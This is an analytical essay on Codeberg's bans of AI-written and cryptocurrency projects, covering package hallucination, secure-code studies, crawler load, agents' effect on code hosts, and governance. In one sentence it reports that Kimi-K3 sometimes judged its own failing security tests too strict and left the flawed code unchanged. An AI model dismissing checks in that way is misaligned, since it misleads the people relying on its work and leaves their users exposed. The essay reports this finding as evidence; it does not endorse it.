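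The most useful names for an attacker are those that several models invent. All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 names, though registry rules block some of them. He estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160. Yet hardly anyone seems to register the invented names. Of 2,282, 25 had an owner about six months later, and some of those owners may be researchers who wanted to keep attackers away. One of the 25 had certainly carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

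Churilov had the models write code but didn't let them run it. A coding agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error message and can then look for the right package. But once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, so testing the program can miss the malicious package. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that the attacker's code then runs with the agent's own access and could steal data or spread to other systems.

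Developers can avoid most of this risk by checking who publishes each new package and how long it has existed before installing it. People who write code by hand need to do this too, since attackers have been registering misspelt versions of popular package names for more than a decade. As with copied code, one bad suggestion is enough to cause harm, so the share of AI-written code in a project is a poor guide to this risk.

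### Who wrote the code and who checked it

Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment directly relevant to the clause, giving four of the models the same 450 tasks with one added sentence that asked for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
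| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

AI wrote all the code in both columns, so Codeberg's rule would treat both versions of each program the same. But for three of the four models, adding one sentence about security made the code far safer, and the programs worked about as often as before. If so little attention to security makes this much difference, a rule based on how much of the code is AI-generated, regardless of that attention, uses the wrong criterion.

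The reminder still left most tasks unsolved. It hardly helped the agent protect private data or prevent attackers from making a server contact addresses it should refuse. A person who knows what the program is for can tell the agent which data to protect, and this is probably where human review helps most.

Tools can do part of the checking. The best model solved 25.1% of the original tasks, but 44.0% were solved by at least one of the six, so a second model might catch some of the first one's mistakes. None of the six solved the other 56%, so it wouldn't catch all of them, and somebody would still have to recognise the secure answer. Training also helps. *SecureVibe* (2026) taught agents to plan and test for security, and they completed more tasks both correctly and securely on four benchmarks. Working longer doesn't seem to be enough, since Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and had the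 best result in Wu and colleagues' tests.

AI tools are also good at finding flaws in existing software, and in 2026 they found large numbers of real ones in both free and commercial programs. Much of that software is older than coding agents, so people had written it, and often reviewed it, without noticing the flaws. This weakens the idea that human authorship is a safeguard in itself. The tools also give the owner of an agent-built project a way to check it that hardly existed a few years ago. Wu and colleagues' security experts used an agent to help write the attacks for their tests. But someone has to read the findings and fix the code, and a developer who has lost interest in a weekend project won't do that, whether or not they wrote it by hand.

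Review can also be worthless. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and often rated their insecure solutions as secure. Those assistants were much weaker than today's, but the overconfidence may well persist. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites more recent work on developers who trust AI output too much and skip critical review. AI agents can make a similar mistake. When Kimi-K3's own tests turned up a security problem, it sometimes treated the test as too strict and left the code unchanged.

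Handwritten hobby projects aren't obviously safer, and "little safeguards" would fairly describe many that Codeberg allows. There seem to be no figures on how many have tests or a second reader, but many have only one developer, and Codeberg has never required outside review for hosting.

The best security argument for the clause is that somebody has thought about every line of a handwritten program at least once, and can usually find the right place in the code when a user reports a vulnerability. If an agent wrote most of a project's code, there's a fair chance that nobody has read it. Codeberg's moderators have no time to find out, so "mostly" AI-written isn't an absurd choice as a rough test for unread code.

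It is still the wrong test for a rule that makes no exception for reviewed code. A developer who reads every edit, looks up the packages and has a second model attack the program has taken more precautions than most hobbyists. The evidence favours a rule about review, but that would be no easier to enforce, because anyone can claim to have read their code. Moderators could at least look for tests and for signs that the owner fixes reported flaws.

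After the xz affair, Codeberg considered a milder approach than a ban. It didn't want to remove malicious code from an otherwise legitimate project, because researchers need access to it, but it was looking for ways to stop people from downloading it by accident. One user suggested a banner on the project's page. If a project's owner admits that nobody has reviewed the code, a similar notice would warn the people at risk, and it could apply to handwritten projects too.

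## The cost and collaboration arguments

The clause mentions only copyright and harmful code, but most of Codeberg's announcement is about the costs of LLMs and their effect on collaboration. Some of those costs come from AI companies and would be the same if nobody had uploaded an AI-written project to the site, so the ban can reduce only the costs that come from the projects themselves.

### Crawlers

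Anyone can download a public repository's files and their history together, in compressed form, with one command, "git clone". Codeberg complains that AI companies' crawlers instead request every page, including each file as it stood at each point in its history, even if it hadn't changed, and every way of filtering the list of issues.

The number of pages grows very quickly. If the student's photo sorter has 40 files and 500 commits, there are up to 20,000 combinations of file and commit. If visitors can switch eight labels on or off in the issue list, choose among three states (open, closed or both) and sort it in eight ways, the list has 6,144 versions, perhaps all made from the same dozen bug reports. The server has to query a database or unpack old files to build these pages. Ordinary visitors mostly want the same few pages, so a host can save time by storing finished copies. This hardly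 helps with crawlers, which request pages that nobody has opened before.

Codeberg used to keep crawlers away for days by blocking certain ranges of internet addresses. By June 2025, Codeberg reported, more and more crawlers were coming through residential proxies, which route requests through ordinary people's internet connections. Each address might make only two requests a day, so limiting requests per address no longer worked. At that rate, a crawler using 10,000 addresses could fetch all 20,000 file pages of the photo sorter in a day, without any address making more requests than a human visitor would.

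Codeberg responded with Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser do a small calculation before the server builds a page that needs a lot of processing. People rarely have to repeat the calculation. Most crawlers at the time didn't do it, so their requests never reached the machines behind Anubis. A crawler's operator can get past this by using a real browser, but then has to spend computing power on the calculation over and over. Codeberg admits that its defences also get in the way of legitimate users, and its administrators would rather have spent the time on new features.

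Banning AI-written projects doesn't stop the crawlers, because they read handwritten code too. It might slightly reduce the number of pages. An agent-built project with 200 files and 5,000 commits can have a million combinations of file and commit, fifty times as many as the photo sorter. In October 2024, Codeberg's *More power for you* said that if crawlers must load its servers, Codeberg would prefer that they do so with content it wants to host. But the saving is small unless AI-written projects make up a large part of the site, and a collection of mostly human-written code may become more attractive to companies looking for training data.

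### The price of a drive

Codeberg used to pay €700 for a type of drive that now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. AI data centres need enormous amounts of memory and fast storage. A few manufacturers make most of the chips, and a new factory takes years to build, so a sudden rise in demand mainly raises prices. According to Codeberg, only the largest cloud companies have reliable supply agreements. An association that buys two drives at a time has to pay the current price.

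Codeberg doesn't name the drive or give the year of the earlier purchase, and the price of one product doesn't show how much hardware prices have risen overall. SourceHut also complains of soaring hardware costs but gives no figures. For Codeberg, the extra €3,000 per drive equals 125 memberships at the minimum fee of €24. Codeberg owns its servers, so it pays the higher price only when it replaces or adds hardware. But it does have to keep up with growing demand for storage, and bought two 8 TB drives in 2025 to do so.

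A hosting rule can save some disk space, which is worth more at the new drive price, though still not very much. If the drive in Codeberg's example also holds 8 TB, and Codeberg keeps three copies of everything, disk space for a user who fills the whole default allowance of about 2.2 GiB costs about €3.30, up from about 60 cents. A thousand such users would need about €3,300 worth of drives.

Drives are only part of the cost. Codeberg estimated in 2024 that all its data would probably fit on a single 12 TB drive, but explained that one cheap drive can't serve thousands of people at once. It needs fast drives, copies of the data, backups at another location and bandwidth for downloads. One of its administrators spent months learning to run the software that spreads the data over several machines, and Codeberg can't buy more of that person's time as easily as it can buy another drive.

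The announcement also covers electricity, drinking water, noise and air pollution near data centres. Codeberg points to Frankfurt, where data centres use 40% of the local electricity, though this figure covers all data centres, not just those for AI. The ban barely affects these problems, because a developer who leaves Codeberg can keep using the same model and store the code elsewhere. Members may still not want their association to be involved in causing them. SourceHut is more direct, writing that it has material reasons to restrict vibe-coded projects but that its decision was "more about politics and ethics than anything else".

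### One developer, ten platforms

Codeberg's strongest cost argument is that some projects with a single developer and virtually no users consume as many resources as some of the site's largest community projects, or more. It says these projects behave as if a large team were working on them, with constant changes, heavy CI/CD and frequent, large release files for many platforms, sometimes seemingly more platforms than the project has users.

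A single person can easily use this much. If a developer's agent pushes fifty times a day, and each push starts a four-minute build for each of ten platforms, the builds take about 33 hours of machine time a day. If each finished program is 30 MB, one release for all ten platforms is 300 MB, and the sixth release exceeds the default allowance for such files. Someone who writes code by hand could configure the same builds, but probably wouldn't have fifty changes a day to test.

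Codeberg hasn't published how many of these projects it has found or what share of its storage and computing time AI-written projects use, so readers can't judge how serious the problem is. In blog posts from before the vote, it attributed its problems to other causes. In 2024, it found encrypted personal backups among the largest repositories and couldn't tell what many of the others were for. In May 2025, it wrote that storage capacity was "not an issue right now" and complained mainly about crawlers and pirated material. A month later, it found that container images and software packages took up far more space than expected.

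None of this contradicts the later complaint, since coding agents became much more common in between. But Codeberg runs the servers, so it could have given members a list of its twenty heaviest users and noted which projects had agents' signatures throughout their history. That list would have answered the question one member tried to ask at the assembly.

SourceHut reports a similar experience, also without figures. It adds that the heavy use can lead to outages and that owners often abandon these projects afterwards. SourceHut runs different software from Codeberg and serves different people, so its account makes Codeberg's more believable. But both organisations also dislike AI for other reasons, and may notice a wasteful project more readily when an agent wrote it.

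### Agents' load on GitHub

GitHub has published much better figures on how agents affect a code host. It counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That month, agents wrote the first drafts of 110 million pull requests, over 40% of the total, compared with 17% in March.

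CI/CD use grew as well. Smith (2026), in *Developer Weekly Briefing*, reports four times as many runs on GitHub Actions as a year before. Smith explains that a developer pushes a few times a day, while an agent may go through dozens of commit cycles in that time, often in several repositories at once. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, wrote in an earlier post, quoted by Willison (2026), that GitHub Actions ran for 500 million minutes a week in 2023 and a billion in 2025, and had already reached 2.1 billion in one unfinished week in April 2026.

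GitHub struggled to keep up. In April, it raised its expansion target from ten to thirty times its existing capacity and blamed agents (Brightmoor 2026, *Ninety million pull requests*). In August, several of its services were down for over seven hours because part of a data centre couldn't handle a new peak in traffic (Engadget, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*). Over the year, GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage (Tom's Hardware, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*). The added storage is more than 13,000 times the 12 TB that would have held all of Codeberg's data in 2024. GitHub also plans to separate computing from storage, which it expects to increase throughput by up to 35 times (Hüber, *GitHub*). Codeberg can't afford to handle similar growth this way.

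GitHub also found that, among repositories created during the year, those with an instruction file for agents averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. EconoTimes cautions that the comparison doesn't show that the file explains the gap. People who are busy with a project may be more likely to add the file.

If the ratio of eight to one also held on Codeberg, mostly AI-written projects would produce 14% of the commits if they made up 2% of all projects, and 47% if they made up 10%. Commits are only a rough measure of storage and computing time, and GitHub's totals include private company projects that Codeberg wouldn't accept. Still, the GitHub data make it hard to dismiss Codeberg's concern as prejudice. A few hundred such projects could plausibly strain three servers through the builds and files they generate, which Codeberg can measure without finding out who wrote the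 code.

### Single-use software

Codeberg also argues that LLMs weaken collaboration. The stranger who fixed the photo sorter for one brand of phone sent the student her change. If she had an agent, she might instead ask it to write a new photo sorter for her own phone. She would get what she wanted, perhaps faster, but the student's program would still have the fault, and the next person with that phone would run into it. If she published her version, there would be two photo sorters, and quite possibly nobody would maintain the second.

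Codeberg calls programs that an agent builds for one person "single-use software" and describes a vicious cycle. Reviewing contributions takes more work because many are careless, and people trust each other less. This makes working together less rewarding, so more people have an agent build something just for them. Fewer people are then left to improve the shared programs.

The first step of this argument is plausible and not entirely bad. Many people who now build their own small tool would never have contributed to someone else's, and some would have gone without. Codeberg doesn't offer evidence that people who used to contribute have stopped. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* presents the quarter as a banner one for collaboration, with pushes and pull requests from developers in one country or region to public repositories in another up 16% from the last quarter of 2025. This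 appears to contradict the claim, but the metric can't settle the matter either way because it counts activity, so ten useless pull requests sent abroad by an agent raise it as much as ten good fixes would.

The ban is also a weak remedy for single-use software. It doesn't make the stranger any more likely to help the student, because she can keep her program on her own computer. It could make Codeberg easier to search, as visitors would find fewer abandoned programs among the maintained ones. That would help a person looking for a photo sorter, who can't tell from a polished description whether anyone will answer a bug report. But Codeberg undercuts this benefit in its guidelines. It writes that it won't use its limited resources to store single-use software, yet it expects to tolerate custom scripts and small experiments, the clearest examples of such software.

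### Maintainers' time and trust

The claim that AI-written contributions burden maintainers has better support. GitHub, which sells AI coding tools and has little reason to exaggerate their drawbacks, acknowledged the problem in February 2026. Hiller (2026) reports in *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead* that GitHub's analysis described a widening gap between the numbers of contributors and maintainers, made worse by low-quality generated pull requests.

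The September figures show how fast the gap may have grown. If 110 million pull requests were a little over 40% of the total, GitHub users opened up to 275 million that month. The same calculation for March gives about 108 million. Much of this happens inside companies or in projects where people review their own agents' work, so volunteers don't have to review all of it. But a volunteer who has five free hours a week and needs half an hour to assess each submission can assess only ten, even if nine are worthless. Neither set of figures measures the hours that maintainers spend on review.

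Flathub, an app store for Linux, restricted AI-assisted code shortly before Codeberg did. OMG! Ubuntu writes that Flathub's volunteer reviewers were overwhelmed by automated submissions of throwaway projects. A project that nobody will ever use still takes up a Flathub reviewer's time before it's published, whereas Codeberg can host one without anyone noticing it. Flathub's experience is therefore a better argument for restricting what people submit for review than for restricting what they host.

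Despite its objections, SourceHut accepts that LLMs have made free software more robust by finding bugs. But good and bad reports now look alike at first. A long, careful description used to be some evidence that its author had spent time on the problem. An agent can now produce one in seconds, so maintainers have to check the content, and honest newcomers have a harder time earning trust.

In 2025, Codeberg reported spam campaigns that included AI-generated fake issues in its users' repositories, which its existing spam rules already covered. The new clause bans projects, so it does almost nothing about careless pull requests from people who host their own projects elsewhere. If it attracts people who prefer to work without agents, it might indirectly help trust, because maintainers on Codeberg could assume a bit more good faith than those on GitHub. This would depend on people following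 the rule, since Codeberg won't check much.

### Developers without a community

マリウス takes particular offence at the announcement's section "The development team of none", in which Codeberg suggests that many vibe coders don't realise they have no community. マリウス argues that most handwritten free software has no community either. マリウス has published small tools for decades, since before GitHub existed, and none of them ever had a community in Codeberg's sense.

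マリウス also finds it somewhat hypocritical of Codeberg to lecture anyone about community, since its own software, Forgejo, inherited contributors that Gitea had spent about six years attracting. This is a good jab but a weak argument, because Codeberg can still be right about the cost of one-person projects, whatever Forgejo owes to Gitea.

The objection is strong against the idea that software needs a community to be worth hosting, since plenty of useful tools have one author, and someone who reports a bug is already taking part in a small way. It is weaker against the complaint about resources. A person who writes every line by hand can produce only so much code to build and store, so they usually use few of Codeberg's resources, with or without a community. With an agent, the same person can produce as much code as a team while still having only a handful of users. Codeberg would have done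 better to leave out the remarks about loneliness and compare the resources a project uses with how many people benefit from it.

マリウス accepts that AI-driven repositories strain servers and produce unmanageable numbers of poor issues and pull requests, but disputes the remedy. Codeberg already has some experience with the alternative that マリウス prefers.

### Quotas and payment

マリウス's plan combines declared AI use with separate servers, quotas and possibly payment. Codeberg's members approved storage quotas in May 2023 and wanted them in force by June 2024, but the software wasn't ready in time. Codeberg then planned to introduce restrictions gradually from 16 May 2025, but according to its June newsletter, the limit was still set to "unlimited". In a guide updated a year later, Laoutaris describes the quotas as enforced.

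The limits apply to everyone, whoever wrote the code. People who exceed them without an exception can't upload anything more, but Codeberg had no plans to delete what they had already stored. This seems a fairly gentle way to restrain the agent-built application, and it also works on pirated games and encrypted backups, which the AI clause doesn't cover. Codeberg's default allowance is also more than twice Bitbucket's free one. Bitbucket, a commercial code host, has limited each free workspace to 1 GB in total since 2025, according to Atlassian's *Important changes coming to Bitbucket Cloud's free plan*.

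Codeberg said the main obstacle to turning on the quotas was the work of reviewing requests from legitimate projects that needed more space. It planned to grant most exceptions automatically, based on such things as an account's age, its owner's contributions to well-known projects, membership in the association and the popularity of the owner's projects. Newcomers with large projects would probably still have to ask.

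The storage quotas also don't cover CI/CD, which may be the larger problem with agents. Users have to request access to one of Codeberg's two CI/CD services, Woodpecker CI, but Laoutaris notes that they can use the other, Forgejo Actions, without asking. A monthly limit on computing time there would stop the developer whose builds take 33 hours a day, whether or not an agent wrote the code.

Declaring AI use adds little to a system of quotas for all users, which needs neither declarations nor separate servers. If a declaration leads to a smaller allowance or a bill, some owners won't make it, and moderators will again have to work out who wrote what. It would also be odd for the association to buy separate servers for declared projects when it is trying to avoid buying hardware at current prices.

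Charging users is harder to arrange, since Codeberg believes in running on donations. SourceHut charges, and in late 2025 DeVault (2025) proposed standard prices of €4, €8 and €12 for new customers, with free service for people who can't afford them. But users choose which price to pay based on their means, so a developer whose agent commits all day can pay as little as one who commits once a week. This may be why SourceHut has trouble with wasteful projects even though it charges. A fee would discourage waste only if it rose with use, and Codeberg would then have to measure use, send bills and deal with people who don't pay.

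The best cost argument for the clause is that it could save moderators time. Agents can produce large projects faster than volunteers can review requests for more space, and they can also write convincing requests. Under a rule against mostly AI-written projects, a moderator can refuse a request from a project whose owner says an agent built it, without checking whether the project needs 20 GB. But Codeberg could already refuse such requests, and when the owner doesn't disclose using an agent, finding out takes longer than looking up how much space and computing time the project uses.

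## The ban on cryptocurrency projects

Codeberg's members also approved a clause against cryptocurrency projects, citing the site's reputation rather than its costs. A cryptocurrency is digital money that no bank controls. Its users' computers keep a shared record of payments, usually a blockchain, which links each new block to the one before so that nobody can alter an old payment without being noticed.

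### Date, vote and reasons

The cryptocurrency ban was proposed in pull request 1254, "Disallow cryptocurrency projects". マリウス dates it to 2 July 2026, about six days before the ballots went out, and lists it with the AI clause as a proposal to the same assembly. Given that date, the cryptocurrency ban can't have been decided much earlier than the AI ban, and members most likely voted on both in the same two weeks. The Hackaday report that Slashdot quoted says the AI ban followed "on the heels of" the cryptocurrency ban, perhaps because news of the cryptocurrency result spread first. After that result, someone asked in the discussion under the pull request, which traeai reproduces, whether LLM projects would be next.

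The proposal's author announced the result there by writing "This has passed" and posting a picture. Neither the discussion nor Hackaday's report gives a written vote count for the cryptocurrency clause, and the 358 to 144 count is only for the AI clause. A simple majority was enough, so the result shows only that more members voted for the cryptocurrency clause than against it. The announcement by Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues doesn't mention cryptocurrency.

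Codeberg never explained the cryptocurrency clause to its users the way it explained the AI clause. Judging by the replies, the proposal relied on an old forum discussion, two threads on Codeberg's issue tracker and the reasons SourceHut gave for a similar ban in 2022. A commenter who followed the forum link got an error message, perhaps because the forum is closed to non-members.

### "Such as"

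The clause prohibits "content that harms the reputation of Codeberg, such as cryptocurrency related projects". A participant in *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects* points out that it is part of a rule against content that expresses hate or encourages violence. Read literally, the terms treat content that harms Codeberg's reputation, including cryptocurrency projects, as an example of hate.

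The dispute is about whether a rule that uses the words "such as" covers every case of the example it names, or only the cases that fit the general description. If a sign on an office fridge prohibits "food that smells, such as fish", one colleague will conclude that all fish is banned, while another will keep a sealed tin of tuna in there because it doesn't smell.

Most people who joined the discussion read the clause as a ban on every cryptocurrency project. The proposal's title supports this reading, and so does its reliance on SourceHut, which had banned the whole category. The commenter defnull read the clause as applying only to projects that harm Codeberg's reputation, "e.g. by scamming people or doing other shady stuff".

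The presidium indirectly sided with defnull. It locked the discussion because outsiders were apparently flooding it, and referred readers to defnull's comment for the interpretation. One critic, who had just argued for the broad reading, apologised but still found it "truly bizarre" that anyone should have to search a thread to learn what the rule means.

A developer with an honest project can reasonably rely on the presidium's reading for now, but under that reading the clause adds almost nothing to the earlier terms. Defnull concedes that a scam would already have broken them. The provision that Dr_Jeff quotes also let Codeberg suspend accounts for harming the association in ways the terms didn't list. Members didn't need a new clause to ban scams, so many of those who voted for it probably wanted what the title described.

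The broad reading also persists outside the thread. The developer who set up a shared space on Codeberg for projects in the programming language Haskell warns in *Haskell on Codeberg* that the site "has a policy against LLMs and crypto projects". That's a fair summary of what the terms appear to mean without defnull's comment.

The clause is also broader than its title. When a commenter suggested adding "but not limited to" before the example, the proposal's author replied that this was already the spirit of the vote. Cryptocurrency is therefore only one example of content that may harm Codeberg's reputation, and moderators could also apply the clause to, say, a tool for buying fake followers. Another commenter asked for a definition of "cryptocurrency-related", but nobody gave one.

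### A wallet, a plug-in, a privacy coin and a log

The table applies both readings to four invented projects, each written by honest people.

| Project | Allowed if the clause covers all cryptocurrency projects? | Allowed if it covers only harmful ones? |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet, which stores the secret keys that let people spend their coins | No | Yes |
| A plug-in that lets online shops accept Bitcoin | No | Yes |
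| The software of a privacy coin, which hides who paid whom | No | Uncertain |
| A tamper-evident log that uses no coin | Yes, unless "related" includes shared techniques | Yes |

Whether the wallet is allowed depends on which reading applies, but a wallet that secretly sent the keys to its author would have to be removed under both. One commenter suggested separating projects that try to harvest people's money from those that try to secure it, and thought that a project without its own coin or any means of speculation must be the second kind. The distinction is sensible, but the test doesn't work, because a fake wallet can steal Bitcoin without having its own coin.

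A plug-in that lets an online shop accept Bitcoin shows how broadly "related" can be read. The shop may sell ordinary goods, and Bitcoin may be one of many payment options. If the plug-in has its own repository, the broad reading excludes it. If it's a folder inside a large shop program, the same reading might exclude the whole program or nothing, and the clause doesn't specify which.

The privacy coin is the hardest case because defnull's reading doesn't settle whose behaviour counts. The developers deceive nobody, and the software works as promised. But criminals value hidden payments too, and a newspaper could report that Codeberg hosts a ransomware gang's preferred coin. The project can stay if only the developers' conduct matters, but if the harm lies in what outsiders think of Codeberg, moderators could remove it without accusing its developers of anything.

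In the log, each entry contains a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. A hospital could use this to prove that nobody has edited the list of who opened a patient's file. Blockchains use the same technique. Git also uses it, calculating each commit's ID partly from the previous commit's, so a ban on the technique would cover every repository on Codeberg.

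Some commenters feared something close to that. One listed libraries for digital signatures and fingerprints as possible "cryptocurrency related projects", along with a personal example, a toolkit for a data format that the cryptocurrency Cardano uses heavily. Another joked that Codeberg should ban Zig too, because software that helps run the cryptocurrency Solana uses it. Guix, a free system for building and installing software, would be another candidate. Bitcoin's main program relies on it, and fanquake (2025), in *[28.x] Backport guix*, updated the program's build files when Guix moved to Codeberg.

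These fears are exaggerated. A general tool doesn't become a cryptocurrency project because a cryptocurrency uses it, and no moderator has suggested otherwise. But the ban could affect DirectDemocracy, a real project in the discussion. It is an electronic voting app that pays users a daily basic income in its own currency, the drachma. According to its developer, the drachma loses value by design, so nobody can profit from hoarding it, and it doesn't need the energy-intensive calculations behind Bitcoin. It would still be banned under the broad reading, but probably not under defnull's. The developer had chosen Codeberg for its politics and ruled out GitHub.

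### SourceHut's ban of 2022

*SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed* (DeVault, 2022) announced SourceHut's ban on 31 October 2022. DeVault's main reasons were that cryptocurrency was mostly used for fraud and risky investments that exploit people in economic hardship, that it helped criminals with ransomware, illicit trade and evading sanctions, and that it wasted energy and electronics. He added that hosting such projects exposed new victims to scams and harmed SourceHut's reputation.

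The energy argument was already too broad at the time. It applies to Bitcoin, where computers compete to add the next block by doing huge numbers of calculations. But Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had abandoned that method six weeks earlier, cutting its electricity use by more than 99%.

DeVault included blockchain projects in the ban "for the time being", although he accepted that the basic idea might be useful. SourceHut's written ban therefore went further than Codeberg's clause, and our hospital log would have been at risk if its developers had advertised it as a blockchain. But developers who thought their project avoided these problems could ask for permission to host it or appeal against its removal. A SourceHut user interested in verifiable audit logs questioned the ban and recalled DeVault's answer as "it depends, what did you have in mind?" Projects that only asked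 for donations in cryptocurrency could stay, though DeVault strongly discouraged the practice.

Affected projects had two months to leave, until 1 January 2023. SourceHut's terms required it to notify all users of the change. DeVault pointed them to a tool for exporting their data and named Codeberg as one of the places that could take it.

Codeberg borrowed SourceHut's reasons, but its clause has no deadline, procedure for exceptions or exemption for donations. Users like マリウス learned of the clause only when it was final. A deadline matters more for cryptocurrency projects than for AI-written code, because a wallet can't comply by changing how it is developed. SourceHut's 2026 ban on AI assistance, by contrast, let existing projects stay if they stopped using AI in future work.

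### Reputation as a ground

The developer of the data toolkit asked whose opinion would determine whether a project had damaged Codeberg's reputation, and wondered whether it would be that of a committee or corporate sponsors. The terms don't specify this, and they don't require evidence that a project has made anyone think less of Codeberg. Developers can check whether a licence is on an approved list, but they have no similar way to find out how a project will affect people's opinion of Codeberg.

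マリウス suspects that Codeberg chose the word because it had no solid reason for a ban and no record of enough bad cases to justify one. The reasons that commenters quoted from the proposal include fraud, which is a solid reason, but no figures on fraudulent projects on Codeberg. The declarations and disclaimers that マリウス proposes for AI-generated code would also apply to cryptocurrency repositories. They might protect the association's reputation, but they wouldn't protect victims, because a scammer would be unlikely to make the declaration, and the warning would then appear only on honest projects.

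The clause has also lost Codeberg some goodwill. The toolkit's developer decided to leave, although none of the projects involved was about cryptocurrency. Sudhanshu K (2026) reports in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* that the web browser Helium removed the copies of its repositories from the site. Codeberg's vote also illustrates a worry raised by Bitcoin's developers, who have been discussing whether to leave GitHub. One participant in *Migrating Off GitHub* prefers a distributed or self-hosted system, because a provider that seems fine today may change when its management does.

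### People who depend on these tools

DeVault counts evading sanctions among the harms of cryptocurrency. A commenter on Codeberg's proposal replied that evading sanctions also lets ordinary people in sanctioned countries buy goods and receive money from abroad. The commenter gave the example of a transgender person in Russia who opposes the war and pays a laboratory for hormones with the privacy coin Monero, and whose friend rents a foreign server to get around internet censorship.

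This is a strong objection to banning the whole category. Nobody can tell from a wallet's code whether a ransomware gang or a dissident will use it, and a rule that excludes the wallet affects both. Removing the repository wouldn't delete the wallet from anyone's phone, and the developers could move it elsewhere. But the commenter expects them to end up either with a large company that may impose its own restrictions or on a less reliable server they run themselves. An interruption in security updates would inconvenience most users and could endanger someone hiding payments from the police.

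As the presidium reads the clause, most such tools can stay. But another commenter, who is building privacy software for people at risk, concluded from the clause that Codeberg could no longer host it. The commenter was probably wrong, but could not have known that from the terms.

### Fraud and a charity's name

Supporters of the clause can point to a real problem with scams. Even マリウス accepts that cryptocurrency may have produced more outright scams than almost any other area of software. A code host can unintentionally make a scam more convincing. Someone who receives a link to a fake wallet on Codeberg and looks up the site will find a respected German nonprofit with published code and no advertising. Because Codeberg depends on donations and volunteers, it needs a good reputation more than a company with paying customers does.

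Wikipedia's volunteers also cited the risk to their movement's reputation, among other arguments, when they supported a proposal that the Wikimedia Foundation stop accepting cryptocurrency donations, according to Cointelegraph's *Wikimedia community supports proposal to stop foundation from accepting crypto donations*. The parallel is limited because a charity benefits from a donation it accepts, while Codeberg gains nothing from hosting one wallet among 300,000 repositories. Few people would also take hosting it as an endorsement.

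Codeberg also doesn't need a rule about cryptocurrency to address fraud. GitHub hosts Bitcoin's main program and instead prohibits specific conduct, such as soliciting for get-rich-quick schemes. Codeberg could prohibit fake wallets and fraudulent investment schemes by name in its terms, so that it no longer needs the word "reputation" to deal with them.

The best argument for banning the whole category is that it saves moderators work. They can see within a minute that a project is a wallet, but may need days to find out whether it's a scam, and by then someone may have lost money to it. SourceHut's approach keeps most of that advantage because it bans projects by default and requires developers to make the case for an exception. The presidium's reading is fairer to honest developers but loses that advantage, since moderators must again decide whether each project does harm.

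## Whether a code host should exclude lawful free software

An honest cryptocurrency wallet and an AI-written script for sorting invoices are both legal, and their authors can release both under a free licence. Codeberg's terms exclude the script and, on the broad reading, the wallet. Ronacher and マリウス object that a host for free software shouldn't make this kind of choice, or at least not in this way, but neither argues that the exclusion is unlawful.

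### Predictability and constitutions

Ronacher needs the site that stores his code to be "predictable and reasonably neutral" towards the free software on it, but he doesn't need it to be democratic. He thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can do worse at this than a company. He doesn't explain why, but there is a simple argument for it. A company that sells services to developers earns more when more of them use its site, so it has little reason to care how they write their code, and users can rely on that for as long as the business model lasts. An association's members can vote to remove a group of projects for reasons the projects' owners couldn't have foreseen.

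Codeberg's *Bylaws* commit the association to the "creation, collection, distribution and preservation" of free software and free content, and require it to spend its money only on its stated purposes. They protect the association and its members, but not the projects on its servers. To expel a member, the presidium needs an important reason and a two-thirds majority, and it must give the member two weeks to answer the accusations. The bylaws contain no similar protections for someone whose repository the moderators want to delete.

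A higher voting threshold wouldn't have helped Ronacher, since more than two thirds voted for the AI clause. Procedural limits would have helped him more. Codeberg could promise to announce any new category ban well before the vote, give existing projects a fixed period to adapt or leave, and hear from an owner before removing anything. SourceHut, where the staff decide, came closer to this, even though its rule is much stricter. It asked its users first, ruled out punishing past AI use, and offered to help affected projects plan their move. A host can therefore be quite predictable without being neutral, and predictability is the more reasonable of Ronacher's two demands.

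Codeberg had also given up an outside check on its decisions in 2025, when its members adopted a broader licence rule that made Codeberg, instead of two outside organisations, the judge of what counts as free. Codeberg presented this as an additional benefit because it strengthened the association's "own governance and independence". But a list kept by an outside organisation has advantages for a project that wants to know whether Codeberg will still accept it in five years.

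Companies are also unpredictable because their owners can sell them. GitHub's users had no say when Microsoft bought it. In the Zig Software Foundation's announcement of its move, the writer recalls hoping, at the time of the sale, for five more good years. Nobody can buy Codeberg this way. Its members can't take a share of its assets, and if it dissolves, the assets must go to a public or charitable body that will use them for education. Compared with GitHub, Codeberg probably gives maintainers more certainty about who will control the site in ten years, but less about whether their project will still be welcome.

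GitHub isn't fully neutral either. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibit, for example, excessive automated bulk activity and activity done in return for cryptocurrency giveaways. The software lawyer Kyle Mitchell explains in *Acceptable Use* (2020) that online services commonly forbid uses that their software allows, and that nearly all of them reserve the right to remove people for reasons the rules don't list. But GitHub's limits are mostly about what people do with the site, so a developer can usually comply by behaving differently there, whereas Codeberg's AI clause concerns what happened on the developer's own computer before the upload.

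### Whether it's censorship

マリウス left GitHub partly because of stories about legitimate developers losing their accounts to arbitrary bans, and chose Codeberg for its freedom. In マリウス's view, a host that bans a whole category for its reputation is judging code by whether it fits a position the host has taken, instead of whether it is legal, works or is useful, and this is "closer to censorship than it might seem".

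The word "ban" fits a government better than a code host. A government that bans a program can punish anyone who passes it on, while Codeberg can only delete the copy on its servers. A free licence lets anyone share a program but doesn't oblige anyone to store it. Still, a host's refusal can make a program harder to find and less trusted, and the distinction may matter little to a developer who depended on the host.

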